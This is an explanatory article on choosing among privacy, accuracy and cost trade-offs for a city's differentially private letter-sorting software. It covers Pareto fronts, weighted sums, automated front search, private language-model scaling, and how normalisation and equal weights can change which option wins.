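| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

An option would need a smaller shortfall on all three objectives to beat B, and it would then dominate B. So the recipe works for any Pareto-optimal option whose shortfalls are all above zero. It fails for A, which has no shortfall on privacy, because it would require dividing by zero. *SURFACE* (2026), a paper on tracing Pareto fronts, avoids this by measuring distances from a reference point slightly better than the best value of every objective. It also writes the formula in terms of the reciprocals of the weights, so the numbers a user enters describe the direction from the reference point to the chosen option.

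A weight therefore means something different under each rule. Under a weighted sum, weights of 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15 favour A, which scores 0.70 to B's 0.54. Under the worst-shortfall rule, the same weights allow accuracy to fall short about three and a half times as far as privacy. So a committee's agreement on weights settles little until it has also agreed on a rule.

### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced options

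If the city doesn't know its weights, it could try many and look at the options they produce. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained why this gives a lopsided picture even when the front has no dents. Each weight corresponds to a slope of the front, not a position along it. Evenly spaced weights give roughly evenly spaced slopes, but most of a front's length can have nearly the same slope, so few of the weights pick options there.

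*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) has a test curve on which this is easy to calculate. Let x be one objective, say privacy loss, and y another, say the error rate, both scaled from 0 to 1 with smaller values better. The front is

y = (4/3) · (1/(1 + x)² − 1/4).

A weighted sum with weight w on x and 1 − w on y is smallest where the slope of this curve is −w/(1 − w). The slope runs from −2.67 at x = 0 to −0.33 at x = 1, so only weights between 0.25 and 0.73 lead to points in between. Eleven evenly spaced weights give these results:

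| Weight on x | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen x | 1 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 |

Six of the eleven weights lead to one of the two ends of the front. There, an official could raise the weight on privacy from 0.75 to 0.95 to satisfy a campaigner without changing the choice.

A second test curve, y = 1 − x/2 − x²/2, bulges away from the origin. Every point on it is Pareto-optimal, but minimizing a weighted sum of x and y selects only the endpoints. Any weight on x below 0.5 gives x = 1, and any weight above 0.5 gives x = 0. At exactly 0.5, both endpoints score 0.5, while the point at x = 0.5 scores 0.56, which is worse because lower scores are better.

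Such ties are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti proved that for almost every set of positive weights, any options that tie for the win have the same values on every objective, whatever the shape of the front. With two objectives, the exceptions can be listed. When the city scores ε and ignores cost, they occur at privacy weights of about 0.79, 0.66 and 0.24. A weighted sum will therefore nearly always give a single answer, which can make the choice look better founded than it is. In this case, the answer is C at a privacy weight of 0.65 but B at 0.67.

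Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, propose a remedy for the uneven spacing. As the weight changes, the solution moves along the front at a varying speed. Their method estimates this speed from the solutions found so far, then chooses weights that should space the next ones equally along the front. In tests on simple choice problems, simulated control tasks and language model training, it covered the front more evenly than competing methods. It doesn't remove dents, and its guarantees apply to weighted sums on fronts without them.

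### When weighted sums fail in machine learning

Whether a front has dents depends on the problem. Researchers have worked out some of the conditions for machine learning, where a weighted sum of errors is the default way to train one model on several tasks. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied simple linear networks in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. In these networks, the tasks trade off against one another only if the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks. Otherwise, every task can reach its own best result.

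In the narrow case, the attainable results form several curved surfaces that cross each other. With three tasks and a single shared unit, the most balanced result can lie in a valley where surfaces meet, and no choice of weights reaches it. Hu and colleagues showed that, under some technical assumptions, the weighted sum can reach the whole front in this case exactly when the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. For predictions drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the chance that this condition holds shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

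Another test used data from a robot arm, with three tasks that fail the condition. Across 100,000 random sets of weights, the weighted sum produced models that did well on one or two tasks and left much of the middle of the front empty. Two algorithms designed for several objectives found balanced models there.

This is strong evidence about linear networks whose shared layer has either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. The proofs don't cover the sizes in between, and real networks are not linear. In earlier experiments on ordinary neural networks, which Hu and colleagues cite and do not dispute, well-tuned weighted sums did as well as the specialised algorithms.

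Jiang and colleagues describe cases where the weighted sum does reach every Pareto-optimal choice. A problem can have many dents when described by a model's settings but none when described another way. Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. With a suitable penalty for straying from a reference behaviour, the problem has no dents when described by how often the program ends up in each situation and takes each action. Every Pareto-optimal behaviour is then the best choice under some weights.

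Some reinforcement learning problems do have fronts with deep dents, though, including some in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for programs that learn to follow different preferences. Weighted sums approximated these fronts poorly, and a smoothed version of the worst-shortfall rule gave the most reliable results. That rule needs the best value of each objective, which a learning program doesn't know in advance, so the experiments used a running estimate.

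Hu and colleagues suggest randomising as another solution. If a program answers with one model 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time, its average error is 70% of the first model's error plus 30% of the second's. Mixing models this way fills in the dents in the front, and weights can then reach every point on the new front.

The city could try this with A and C, sending 70% of its letters through A and the rest through C. Average accuracy would be 74.8%, which is better than B's 74%. But ε is a bound and doesn't average, so the city can't get that accuracy at the average of the two ε values. Both programs would have been trained on the same archive, so their combined ε could be as high as 4.5. Tossing a coin once and installing only the chosen program would not help either. If anyone could tell which program the city had installed, the guarantee would have to cover the case where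 it was C, and ε would be 4.

### Reading a trade-off rate off a weight

A weight is hard to judge by itself, but together with the normalisation it fixes a trade-off rate. When the city scores ε itself, one extra unit of ε lowers the weighted sum by p/9.5, because the column spans 9.5 units. One extra point of accuracy raises it by a/20. The number of accuracy points that make up for one unit of ε is therefore

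(p / 9.5) ÷ (a / 20).

With weights of 0.72 and 0.28, the city requires a gain of at least 5.4 points per unit of ε. Moving from A to B gains 8 points per unit, but moving from B to C gains only 4, so B wins. The limits of B's range in the table of winners, 0.66 and 0.79, correspond to required rates of 4 and 8.

Miettinen's 1994 survey describes the same thing for smooth fronts, where the rate at which the objectives trade off along the front equals, at the best choice, the rate the decision maker would accept. The decision maker's rate may vary from point to point, since someone may want more accuracy in return for a unit of ε when accuracy is already high. A weighted sum keeps this rate constant on the scales it uses. Miettinen adds that decision makers can hardly ever write down a formula for their preferences, so a fixed rate is better seen as a convenient simplification.

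Suppose a council gives privacy a weight of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly between accuracy and cost. If the city scores privacy on ε, one unit of ε is worth 4.2 points of accuracy, or about $8,400 a year, and C wins. If it scores privacy on the logarithm of ε, each doubling of ε is worth 9.3 points of accuracy, and A wins with 0.56 against 0.54 for C. With the same weights, the city chooses either the most private option or one whose ε is eight times as high, depending on a choice of scale that the council may never have heard about.

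Even on a fixed scale, the ends of the range matter. If D were no longer available, the ε column would run from 0.5 to 4 and accuracy from 70% to 86%. With the same weights, one unit of ε would then be worth 9.1 points instead of 4.2.

The council could avoid much of this by voting on the rates instead of the weights. Weights of 0.25 each on accuracy and cost mean that the city would pay $2,000 a year for one more point of accuracy. With 50,000 letters a year, a point is 500 letters, so the city would pay $4 to keep each of those letters from going astray. Councillors can debate that figure without understanding normalisation.

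## Finding the Pareto-optimal options in practice

Before a real city can compare its options, its staff must build each version of the letter-sorter, train it on the archive and test it. There are far more than five possible versions.

Ordinary training shows the program a batch of letters, works out how its internal numbers should change to sort each letter better, and applies the average of those changes. The usual private version shrinks any letter's change that exceeds a fixed limit before averaging, so that no single letter can affect the program too much, and adds random noise to the average. One can then calculate ε, usually with a tiny δ, from the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of rounds.

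The staff have to choose at least five settings: the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the step size, the amount of noise and the limit on each letter's change. Trying four values of each would take 4⁵ = 1,024 training runs. Many combinations give nearly the same ε but very different accuracy, so most of those runs would produce dominated options.

### Testing one setting at a time

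Avent, González and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts*, began the work of searching for such fronts automatically. Their program, DPareto, takes advantage of a difference between the two objectives. Anyone can calculate ε from the settings before training starts. Accuracy has no formula for most models, so the program has to train a model several times with the same settings and average the results on test data. It works in four steps:

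1. Pick 16 combinations of settings at random, calculate ε for each and measure accuracy.
2. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to each objective. It predicts the value for untried settings and says how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Score untried combinations by how much they are likely to improve the front.
4. Train with the highest-scoring combination, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

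The score in step 3 requires a number for the quality of a whole front. Ignoring cost, we can plot the city's options by ε and error rate, then choose a corner that is as bad as anything worth considering. Avent and colleagues used an ε of 10 and an error rate of 100%. The quality of the front is the area its options dominate, up to that corner. For A, B, C and D, this area is 773, in units of ε times percentage points.

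Suppose the statistical model predicts that an untried combination will have an ε of 2 and an accuracy of 82%. It would add 16 to the area. If it has a 60% chance of landing outside the region that the front already dominates, it scores 0.6 × 16 = 9.6. Another combination, with a predicted ε of 6 and accuracy of 88%, would add only 8, so it scores 7.2 even with a 90% chance. DPareto would train the first combination, although it is riskier. The choice of corner also matters. Option D, for example, adds nothing to the area because its ε of 10 is on the edge.

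Avent and colleagues tested DPareto on two standard tasks: predicting from demographic details whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), and recognising handwritten digits (MNIST). On Adult, 256 combinations of settings chosen by DPareto gave a front similar to the one from 1,500 random combinations. DPareto also did better than grid searches with three values per setting (243 runs) and four values per setting (1,024 runs). The comparison with random search was fair, because the ranges it sampled from came from earlier papers and the researchers' own experience.

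For Adult, the researchers compared DPareto with 19 separate batches of 256 random settings and found a statistically significant advantage for all three types of model. This evidence is incomplete because they ran DPareto only once per model and assumed that another run would come out nearly the same.

DPareto took about 45 seconds in total to choose the settings, less than 0.1% of the time for an Adult front and less than 0.01% for an MNIST front. Training took the rest, so an Adult front must have taken over 12 hours and an MNIST front over five days. DPareto has to wait for each result before it picks the next setting, whereas random search can run on hundreds of machines at once. A city with plenty of hardware and a deadline next week might reasonably prefer random search, even though it wastes more computation.

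Accuracy also varied more between runs with the same settings when ε was small. The city will install only one trained program, so option A's average accuracy of 70% is a less reliable forecast of that program's accuracy than option D's average of 90%.

### Adding fairness, and adding everything else

An average accuracy can hide poor results for one group, as it did for the city's second-language writers. In *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness*, Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023) extended DPareto to a third objective, the gap between the shares of two groups that receive the favourable prediction. On Adult, this could be the share of men predicted to earn over $50,000 minus the share of women. Their program can adjust the training data to shrink the gap, and it searches over the strength of that adjustment along with the other settings. With 250 settings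 chosen by the program and 16 random ones, it found better fronts than 300 random settings or a grid of 256, both on Adult and on a US survey of medical spending.

These are four of the models it found:

| Data | Accuracy (%) | ε | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.75 | 0.39 | 5.2 |
| Adult | 80.50 | 0.06 | 5.5 |
| Medical survey | 84.46 | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Medical survey | 84.72 | 0.25 | 1.8 |

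On Adult, giving up a quarter of a point of accuracy and about a third of a point of fairness cuts ε to a sixth. That is a very good trade unless the limit on the fairness gap falls between the two models' gaps. On the medical survey, the model with an ε of 0.25 is also more accurate, and it would dominate the other model if its fairness gap were not 0.2 points larger. In the same work, the gap varied by 0.1 to 2 points across repeated runs of similar models, so the other model may be on the Pareto front only by chance.

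Privacy and fairness can also seem to improve together. When Ficiu and colleagues lowered ε from 10 to 0.1 on Adult, without any fairness adjustment, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.5% and the gap shrank from 7.6 points to 2.7. They suggest that the noise itself makes the predictions more equal. But the noise may instead be pushing the model towards predicting a low income for everybody. Such a model would be useless, yet it would have no gap and be right about 75% of the time, because about three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. A column for the share of high earners that the model finds would help to tell the two explanations apart.

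*Optimization of privacy-utility trade-offs under informational self-determination* (Asikis and Pournaras, 2020) could test every setting on its list because the options needed no training. It used half-hourly electricity readings from 6,435 customers over 536 days. The power company needs only the daily total, so each customer's meter can add random noise to its readings before sending them, and most of the noise cancels out across thousands of homes. The list had over 20,000 settings of two kinds of noise. The study divided the privacy scale into five bands and kept the setting with the most reliable accuracy in each, which is a form of the threshold method.

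| Setting | No noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy score | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy score | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

None of the six settings dominates another, but no weighted sum of these two scores would select setting 3 or 4, because the straight line from setting 2 to setting 5 passes above both, at 0.88 and 0.78. The choice would jump from setting 2 to setting 5 as soon as the privacy weight passed one-third.

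Asikis and Pournaras also tested letting customers choose their own settings. They simulated over 1,000 ways of dividing the customers among the six settings, and the daily total stayed usable in all of them. A public body that only needs totals may therefore not have to pick one point on the front for everybody. This works less well in a small town, because the noise cancels out less when fewer homes are added together.

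The privacy score in this study is a weighted sum of the noise's average size (weight 0.2), spread (0.4) and unpredictability (0.4), not ε, so the front already depends on weights that the researchers chose. Four of the five selected settings use a new kind of noise, built from powers of sine waves, which can't exceed a fixed size. If the noise never exceeds 2 units, a reported reading of 5 proves that the true one was at least 3. No finite ε allows such certainty unless δ is above zero. The researchers left the question of whether this noise is differentially private to future work.

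A Pareto front becomes less useful as the number of measures grows, because fewer options are ruled out. If ten measures were unrelated, the chance that a given option beats another on all ten would be 1 in 1,024. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, ran into this problem when they judged artificial versions of an Austrian survey on income and living conditions by five measures of risk and five of usefulness. Averaging these into one risk score and one usefulness score avoids the problem and gives a readable chart, but which releases are on the front then depends on how each measure is scaled.

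Suppose releases P and Q are equally useful, and their scores on two risk measures are 0.2 and 0.6 for P and 0.5 and 0.4 for Q. P has the lower average risk, 0.40 against 0.45, so it dominates Q. Now add a third release that scores badly enough on the first measure to double its range, so that rescaling halves P's and Q's scores on that measure. P's average becomes 0.35 and Q's 0.325, so Q now dominates P. Thees and colleagues compared six kinds of chart for showing all the measures together, found that none was best on every criterion, and recommend using several.

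### Modelling the front itself

DPareto builds one statistical model for ε and another for accuracy, both as functions of the settings. Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, skip that stage. They fix ε and tune the other settings for the highest accuracy they can reach, which gives a point on the front directly. The front is then the curve of the best accuracy for each ε. They argue that its shape is predictable, so a few points are enough to draw it.

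Their argument starts with a very small model. A program predicts yes or no from a single measurement by multiplying it by a coefficient, and answers "yes" when the product is positive. To protect the training data, the program adds noise to the coefficient, and the noise changes an answer only if it flips the coefficient's sign. If the coefficient without noise gives the right answer every time, the expected accuracy is

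1 − ½ · exp(−Cε).

C is the size of the coefficient divided by the most that one person's record could change it. Since one record matters less in a larger archive, C grows with the number of records. For C = 1, the formula gives:

| ε | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 55.9 | 61.1 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 99.1 | 99.98 |
| Points gained by the last doubling | – | 5.2 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
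| Points gained per unit of ε | – | 41 | 34 | 24 | 12 | 3 | 0.2 |

Each doubling of ε gains a little accuracy at first, then a lot, then almost nothing, so accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of ε. For real models, Yang and colleagues argue more generally that heavy noise keeps accuracy near a floor, weak noise lets it approach the level of ordinary training, and returns diminish in between. S-shaped curves fitted their measurements well on all six datasets, though some of the curves were only part of an S. On one photograph dataset, accuracy had still not levelled off at an ε of 64.

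The S-shape causes trouble for weighted sums because its lower half is a dent. If privacy is scored on the logarithm of ε, some weights for the curve in the table lead to an ε of 0.125 and others to values from about 2 upwards, but none lead to anything in between. An official who wanted an ε of 1 could not get it by adjusting the weights. Yang and colleagues found a worse pattern on their own curve, where nearly all weights led to one of the two ends.

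But the dent comes from the logarithm. The bottom row of the table shows that the gain per unit of ε shrinks as ε grows, so if the city scores privacy on ε itself, this curve has no dent and a weighted sum can reach every point on it. The same thing happened with the city's option B. Yang and colleagues did not examine whether the measured curves also lose their dents on that scale.

Their own solution closely resembles the worst-shortfall rule. It scores each objective from 0 for the worst value to 1 for the best, divides each score by its weight, and picks the option whose smaller result is largest. On a smooth curve, it picks the point where the two scores are in the same ratio as the weights, so it can pick any point, given the right weights. A choice also implies weights. In the table, an ε of 0.5 has a privacy score of 0.67 and an accuracy score of 0.31, so an official who prefers that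 point behaves as if privacy had a weight of 0.68 and accuracy 0.32.

Yang and colleagues use this to estimate the weights while still searching for the front. Their program shows the user a made-up S-shaped curve, and the user marks the point they like best. The program then updates its estimate of the weights, allowing for some inconsistency in the user's answers. Between questions, it picks an ε to test on the real data and uses about 20 training runs to tune the other settings. Drawing a made-up curve requires no training runs, and a choice from a whole curve is more informative than a choice between two options. In one test, randomly chosen curves were about as informative as carefully chosen pairs, and carefully chosen curves were more informative than both.

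Two of the six datasets, including Adult, contained personal records, and the other four contained images. For the images, the researchers adapted a large model already trained on public images by changing less than half a percent of its parameters. On average over 30 runs, the method estimated the weights more accurately than six rival methods and generally ended closer to the best option.

The users were all simulated, though, and chose points by the same formula built into the program, with weights drawn from the same distribution it used as its starting guess. The experiments therefore show that the method works quickly when people's choices fit these assumptions. Finding out whether officials have stable weights at all would require studies that ask them.

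### What more computing can buy

None of these searches treated cost as an objective, although Avent and colleagues suggested adding running time. Private training uses a lot of computing because of the noise. For a given amount of noise, a batch of 500,000 examples leaves 500 times less of it in the average than a batch of 1,000 does, but the larger batch takes 500 times as much work. A rough formula for the total number of calculations is

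6 × (size of the model) × (batch size) × (length of each example) × (number of rounds).

A fixed computing budget therefore forces a choice between a bigger model, bigger batches and more rounds. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how to make this choice. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters (internal numbers) to fill in missing words under 18 levels of noise, and fitted a function to the results. As in DPareto, they measured performance but calculated ε, so one set of experiments could cover many combinations of ε, batch size and amount of data.

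The rules of thumb from ordinary training were far from optimal for private training, even for a very large ε. The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model on the same budget. Well-chosen settings needed 5 to 100 times less computing than the baselines for comparable privacy and performance, so some private models may seem to need a lot of computing only because their makers chose poor settings.

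Past a certain point, extra computing had almost no benefit unless the amount of data or ε also increased, so even a rich city cannot always avoid the trade-off between privacy and accuracy by spending more.

Google used these results to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, which Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe in *VaultGemma*. They chose its settings from the fitted function, and the final training error was within 1% of the prediction. Accurate prediction matters more here than it did for Adult, because nobody can train hundreds of versions of a model this expensive to find the front. Training ran on 2,048 specialised chips for 100,000 rounds, with an average batch of about 518,000 text passages, or roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations by the formula above.

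The model has an ε of at most 2 and scores as follows on three standard tests, next to two models trained without privacy:

| Model | Easy science questions (%) | Choosing how a text continues (%) | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's makers consider it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap to Gemma 3 is largest on trivia, perhaps because differential privacy prevents a model from learning facts that appear in only a few passages. The table probably doesn't isolate the accuracy lost to privacy, since VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

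The privacy benefit also showed up when the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of about a million training passages. It never continued with the original text, while all the earlier Gemma models reproduced the original text at a detectable rate. But the guarantee protects a passage of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Some documents went into the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For a passage with seven copies, the bound on ε rises from 2 to 14, and δ also increases.

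### A local model or a cloud model

For many public bodies, the practical privacy question is whether documents leave their own systems. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) studies one such case. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold passages that record internal deliberation before a decision, and officials have to find those passages by hand. Software could help, but the documents are not yet cleared for release, so sending them to an outside company is often legally or politically impossible.

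The researchers used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents, of which experts had labelled 1,291 as deliberative. They compared Qwen3.5 9B, which ran on a single graphics card, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs in the cloud, and tried eight ways of instructing each. BERT, an older model trained on labelled sentences, is the best earlier method. In the table, recall is the share of deliberative sentences that the software finds, and precision is the share of the sentences it flags that are deliberative.

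| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled sentences | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.720 | 0.714 |
| Qwen, simple question | 0.458 | 0.708 | 0.556 | 0.493 |
| Qwen, with reasoning steps and hard examples | 0.800 | 0.542 | 0.646 | 0.731 |
| Gemini, simple question | 0.808 | 0.554 | 0.658 | 0.740 |

With the better instructions, the local model finds about 1,033 of the 1,291 sentences and the cloud model about 1,043, so keeping every document in-house means missing only about ten more sentences. With a simple question, the gap would have been over 450 sentences, and an agency that stopped testing there would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy it had to give up for privacy.

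F2 is a variant of the F1 score that treats recall as twice as important as precision. Larooij and Graus prefer it because publishing a sensitive sentence does more harm than flagging a harmless one. Both language models score higher than BERT on F2, though BERT is clearly ahead on F1. Neither language model dominates BERT, because nearly half of their flags are wrong, compared with about a quarter of BERT's. BERT's figures may also be too high, since its training and test sentences could come from the same official. On the hardest group of documents, BERT's recall fell to 0.57, while the local model reached 0.754.

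Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, found a similar pattern in AI assistants that handle everyday office work. Replacing the cloud model Claude Opus 4.6 with the same Qwen model, and changing nothing else, lowered accuracy by 25 to 39 percentage points. After the researchers adapted the prompts, tools and other parts of the system, local set-ups came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average, with fees per query about 800 times lower, not counting hardware and electricity. Cloud models did this adapting by reading records of the local system's failures, so a city that copied the method would have to make sure that those records contained no citizens' letters.

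### Limits of a computed front

A computed front shows only the best options among those tried. On the Adult dataset, Avent and colleagues found that one combination of model and training method was nearly always better than the others. On handwritten digits, two network designs did about equally well when ε was large, but one was much better when ε was small. A city that had tested only the weaker design would have concluded that strong privacy requires giving up more accuracy than it does. Adding a new method can only improve the front or leave it unchanged, so a measured trade-off rate may depend more on which methods the engineers tried than on privacy itself.

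Publishing the front can also leak private information, because the accuracy figures come from the data and each one reveals a little about it. Suppose the city council publishes the accuracy of all five options for a public debate. Each figure depends on a program trained on the archive, so for people whose letters are in it, the only simple guarantee is the sum of the five ε values, 0.5 + 1 + 4 + 10 + 4 = 19.5. That is far weaker than the 4 the city would announce if it chose C. The letters used for testing would need separate protection. A better analysis should give a lower total, because an accuracy score reveals much less than a whole program, but Avent and colleagues left that as an open problem. They assumed that only a few trusted people would see the front.

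Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption and don't count the search towards ε, because outsiders see only the final model. But the final model depends on the search. If the city chose one step size over another because of one woman's letters, that choice carries information about her. The announced ε doesn't account for this, because it covers only training with settings that the city fixed in advance.

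One solution is to search on data that is already public and use the confidential data only for the final run. The US Census Bureau did this when preparing for the 2020 census, drawing its curves from earlier censuses. The city could tune its software on another town's published letters, but it would then be choosing from that town's Pareto front instead of its own.

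## Equal weights and the scales they depend on

A council that can't agree on weights for privacy, accuracy and cost can compromise by giving each a third. No faction gets its preferred weights, and nobody has to defend a number like 0.45. A more careful argument for equal weights applies to an official who has no idea which weights are right and considers every set equally plausible. Each objective's weight then averages one-third across all the sets, so an option's average weighted sum equals its score under equal weights.

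### The evidence from prediction

Psychologists have tested equal weights on tasks such as predicting students' grades from test scores and ratings. The standard method, regression, finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared it with simply adding up the measurements after standardising them, which means subtracting the average of each one and dividing by its standard deviation. These are the correlations between the predictions and what happened:

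| Task | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted weights twice. Fitted weights did better on the diagnoses, where there were 78 patients for each of the 11 measurements. The grade data had only nine students per measurement, and Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per measurement to beat equal weights on new cases.

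The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums are usually highly correlated. If X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes adds the condition that the measurements must not be negatively correlated. Prediction tasks often meet this condition, since good students, for example, tend to have both good grades and good test scores.

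Criteria on a Pareto front tend to conflict. Among the city's four Pareto-optimal options, privacy (scored on ε) and accuracy have a correlation of −0.91. A score with double weight on privacy and one with double weight on accuracy then have a correlation of about −0.4, so they tend to rank the options in opposite orders. The choice of weights therefore matters most when the criteria conflict, which is also when the city needs weights to choose an option.

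The tasks also had a known outcome. Year-end grades show which formula came closest, but no later event will show the city whether four points of accuracy were worth six units of ε. Dawes recommends equal weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, for example when a university selects students for professional fulfilment 20 years on. But test scores and past grades are still evidence about one thing the university wants to know, whereas the city wants a low ε for its own sake.

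Dawes does describe one choice between values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that was more likely to stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it would cause. Policymakers told the researchers Hammond and Adelman that they cared about stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury or endanger bystanders. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

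Equal weights were only partly responsible for this success. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three objectives, so preferring it required no weights. Weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets on the Pareto front. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so weighting the three objectives equally in effect put one-third of the weight on stopping power and two-thirds on harm.

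The letter-sorting city could do the same thing by accident. Suppose it scores privacy on the logarithm of ε, then adds a second privacy column, such as years of storage, that gives every option the same score as the first. Going from three columns to four changes the top-ranked option under equal weights from D to A.

### Equal on which scale?

Equal weights are meaningful only when the measures have a common scale, and Dawes calls adding unstandardised figures nonsensical. American graduate applicants at the time had test scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3 and 4. If the two were added, an applicant with 750 and 3.3 would get 753.3, one with 680 and 3.7 would get 683.7, and grades would hardly ever affect the ranking.

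Normalising to a range of 0 to 1 solves this problem but leaves others. The table shows the city's options under equal weights, with privacy scored on ε, on the logarithm of ε, and on ε after adding a new option F. F has an ε of 50, an accuracy of 91% and a cost of $50,000. The last column divides accuracy by the product of ε and cost, a "value for money" ratio that also seems to treat the three objectives alike.

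| Option | Scored on ε | Scored on log ε | Scored on ε, with F | Accuracy ÷ (ε × cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | **1.75** |
| B | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| C | **0.73** | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.67 | **0.67** | **0.92** | 0.18 |
| E | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| F | – | – | 0.67 | 0.04 |

For C, the first column is (0.63 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3 = 0.73, and for D it is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

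The choice between C and D changes with the privacy scale because the scale sets how much accuracy each increase in ε offsets. Moving from C to D gains four points of accuracy and saves $10,000, which is worth another five points at the earlier rate of $2,000 a point, for a total gain of nine points. When the city scores privacy on ε, each added unit of ε offsets 20/9.5 = 2.1 points. The move adds six units, which offset 12.6 points, so C wins. On the logarithmic scale, each doubling of ε offsets 4.6 points. Going from 4 to 10 is about 1.3 doublings, which offset 6.1 points, so D wins.

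Adding F changes the rates without changing anything about C or D. The ε column now runs from 0.5 to 50, so each extra unit of ε lowers an option's score by only 21/49.5 = 0.42 points, and D's higher ε lowers its score by 2.5 points relative to C. Nobody would choose F, which comes fourth out of six, but its presence makes D's ε of 10 look small, and D now beats C. This is called rank reversal, and whether it happens depends on F's ε. C would still win if F had an ε of 12, and the switch to D comes at about 14. The supplier of D could therefore win the contract by also submitting F as a decoy. Standardising in Dawes's way gives the same winners in all three cases, because the average and the standard deviation also depend on which options are on the list.

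In prediction tasks this hardly matters, since one more applicant barely changes the average of a thousand, but adding an option to a set of five can change the scales a lot. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, a survey of ways to combine environmental measurements, Welsch points out the same problem for indices that governments compare over time, since each new year can shift the minimum, the maximum and the average. Fixing the range in advance prevents this, but somebody has to choose the range. With equal weights and the other two ranges unchanged, C scores best if the city fixes the privacy scale at 0 to 10, and D scores best if it fixes the scale at 0 to 20.

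### Rules that ignore units

Welsch shows the effect of units with figures for the Netherlands. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 thousand tonnes. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so the environment appeared to improve. If phosphorus is measured in hundreds of tonnes instead, its figures become 3,060 and 3,100, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and the environment appears to get worse.

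Multiplying the two numbers and taking the square root avoids the contradiction. The result falls from 253.5 to 249.0 in the original units and from 801.6 to 787.4 in the new ones. A change of unit multiplies both years' results by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. The general form for the city is the weighted product,

accuracyᵃ ÷ (εᵖ × costᶜ),

where the weights a, p and c are exponents. With all three equal to 1, it is the value-for-money ratio that picked A. The city could restate its costs in euros, or measure ε in bits instead of natural units (which divides every value by 0.69), and A would still win. Adding F or removing E makes no difference either, because each option's score depends on its own figures alone.

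But equal exponents imply peculiar trade-offs. Accuracy must rise by about 1% to offset a 1% rise in ε. If A's ε doubled from 0.5 to 1 at the same cost, A would need an accuracy of 140% to keep the same score. A program that sorted letters at random, without looking at the archive, would have an ε of 0 and an infinite score.

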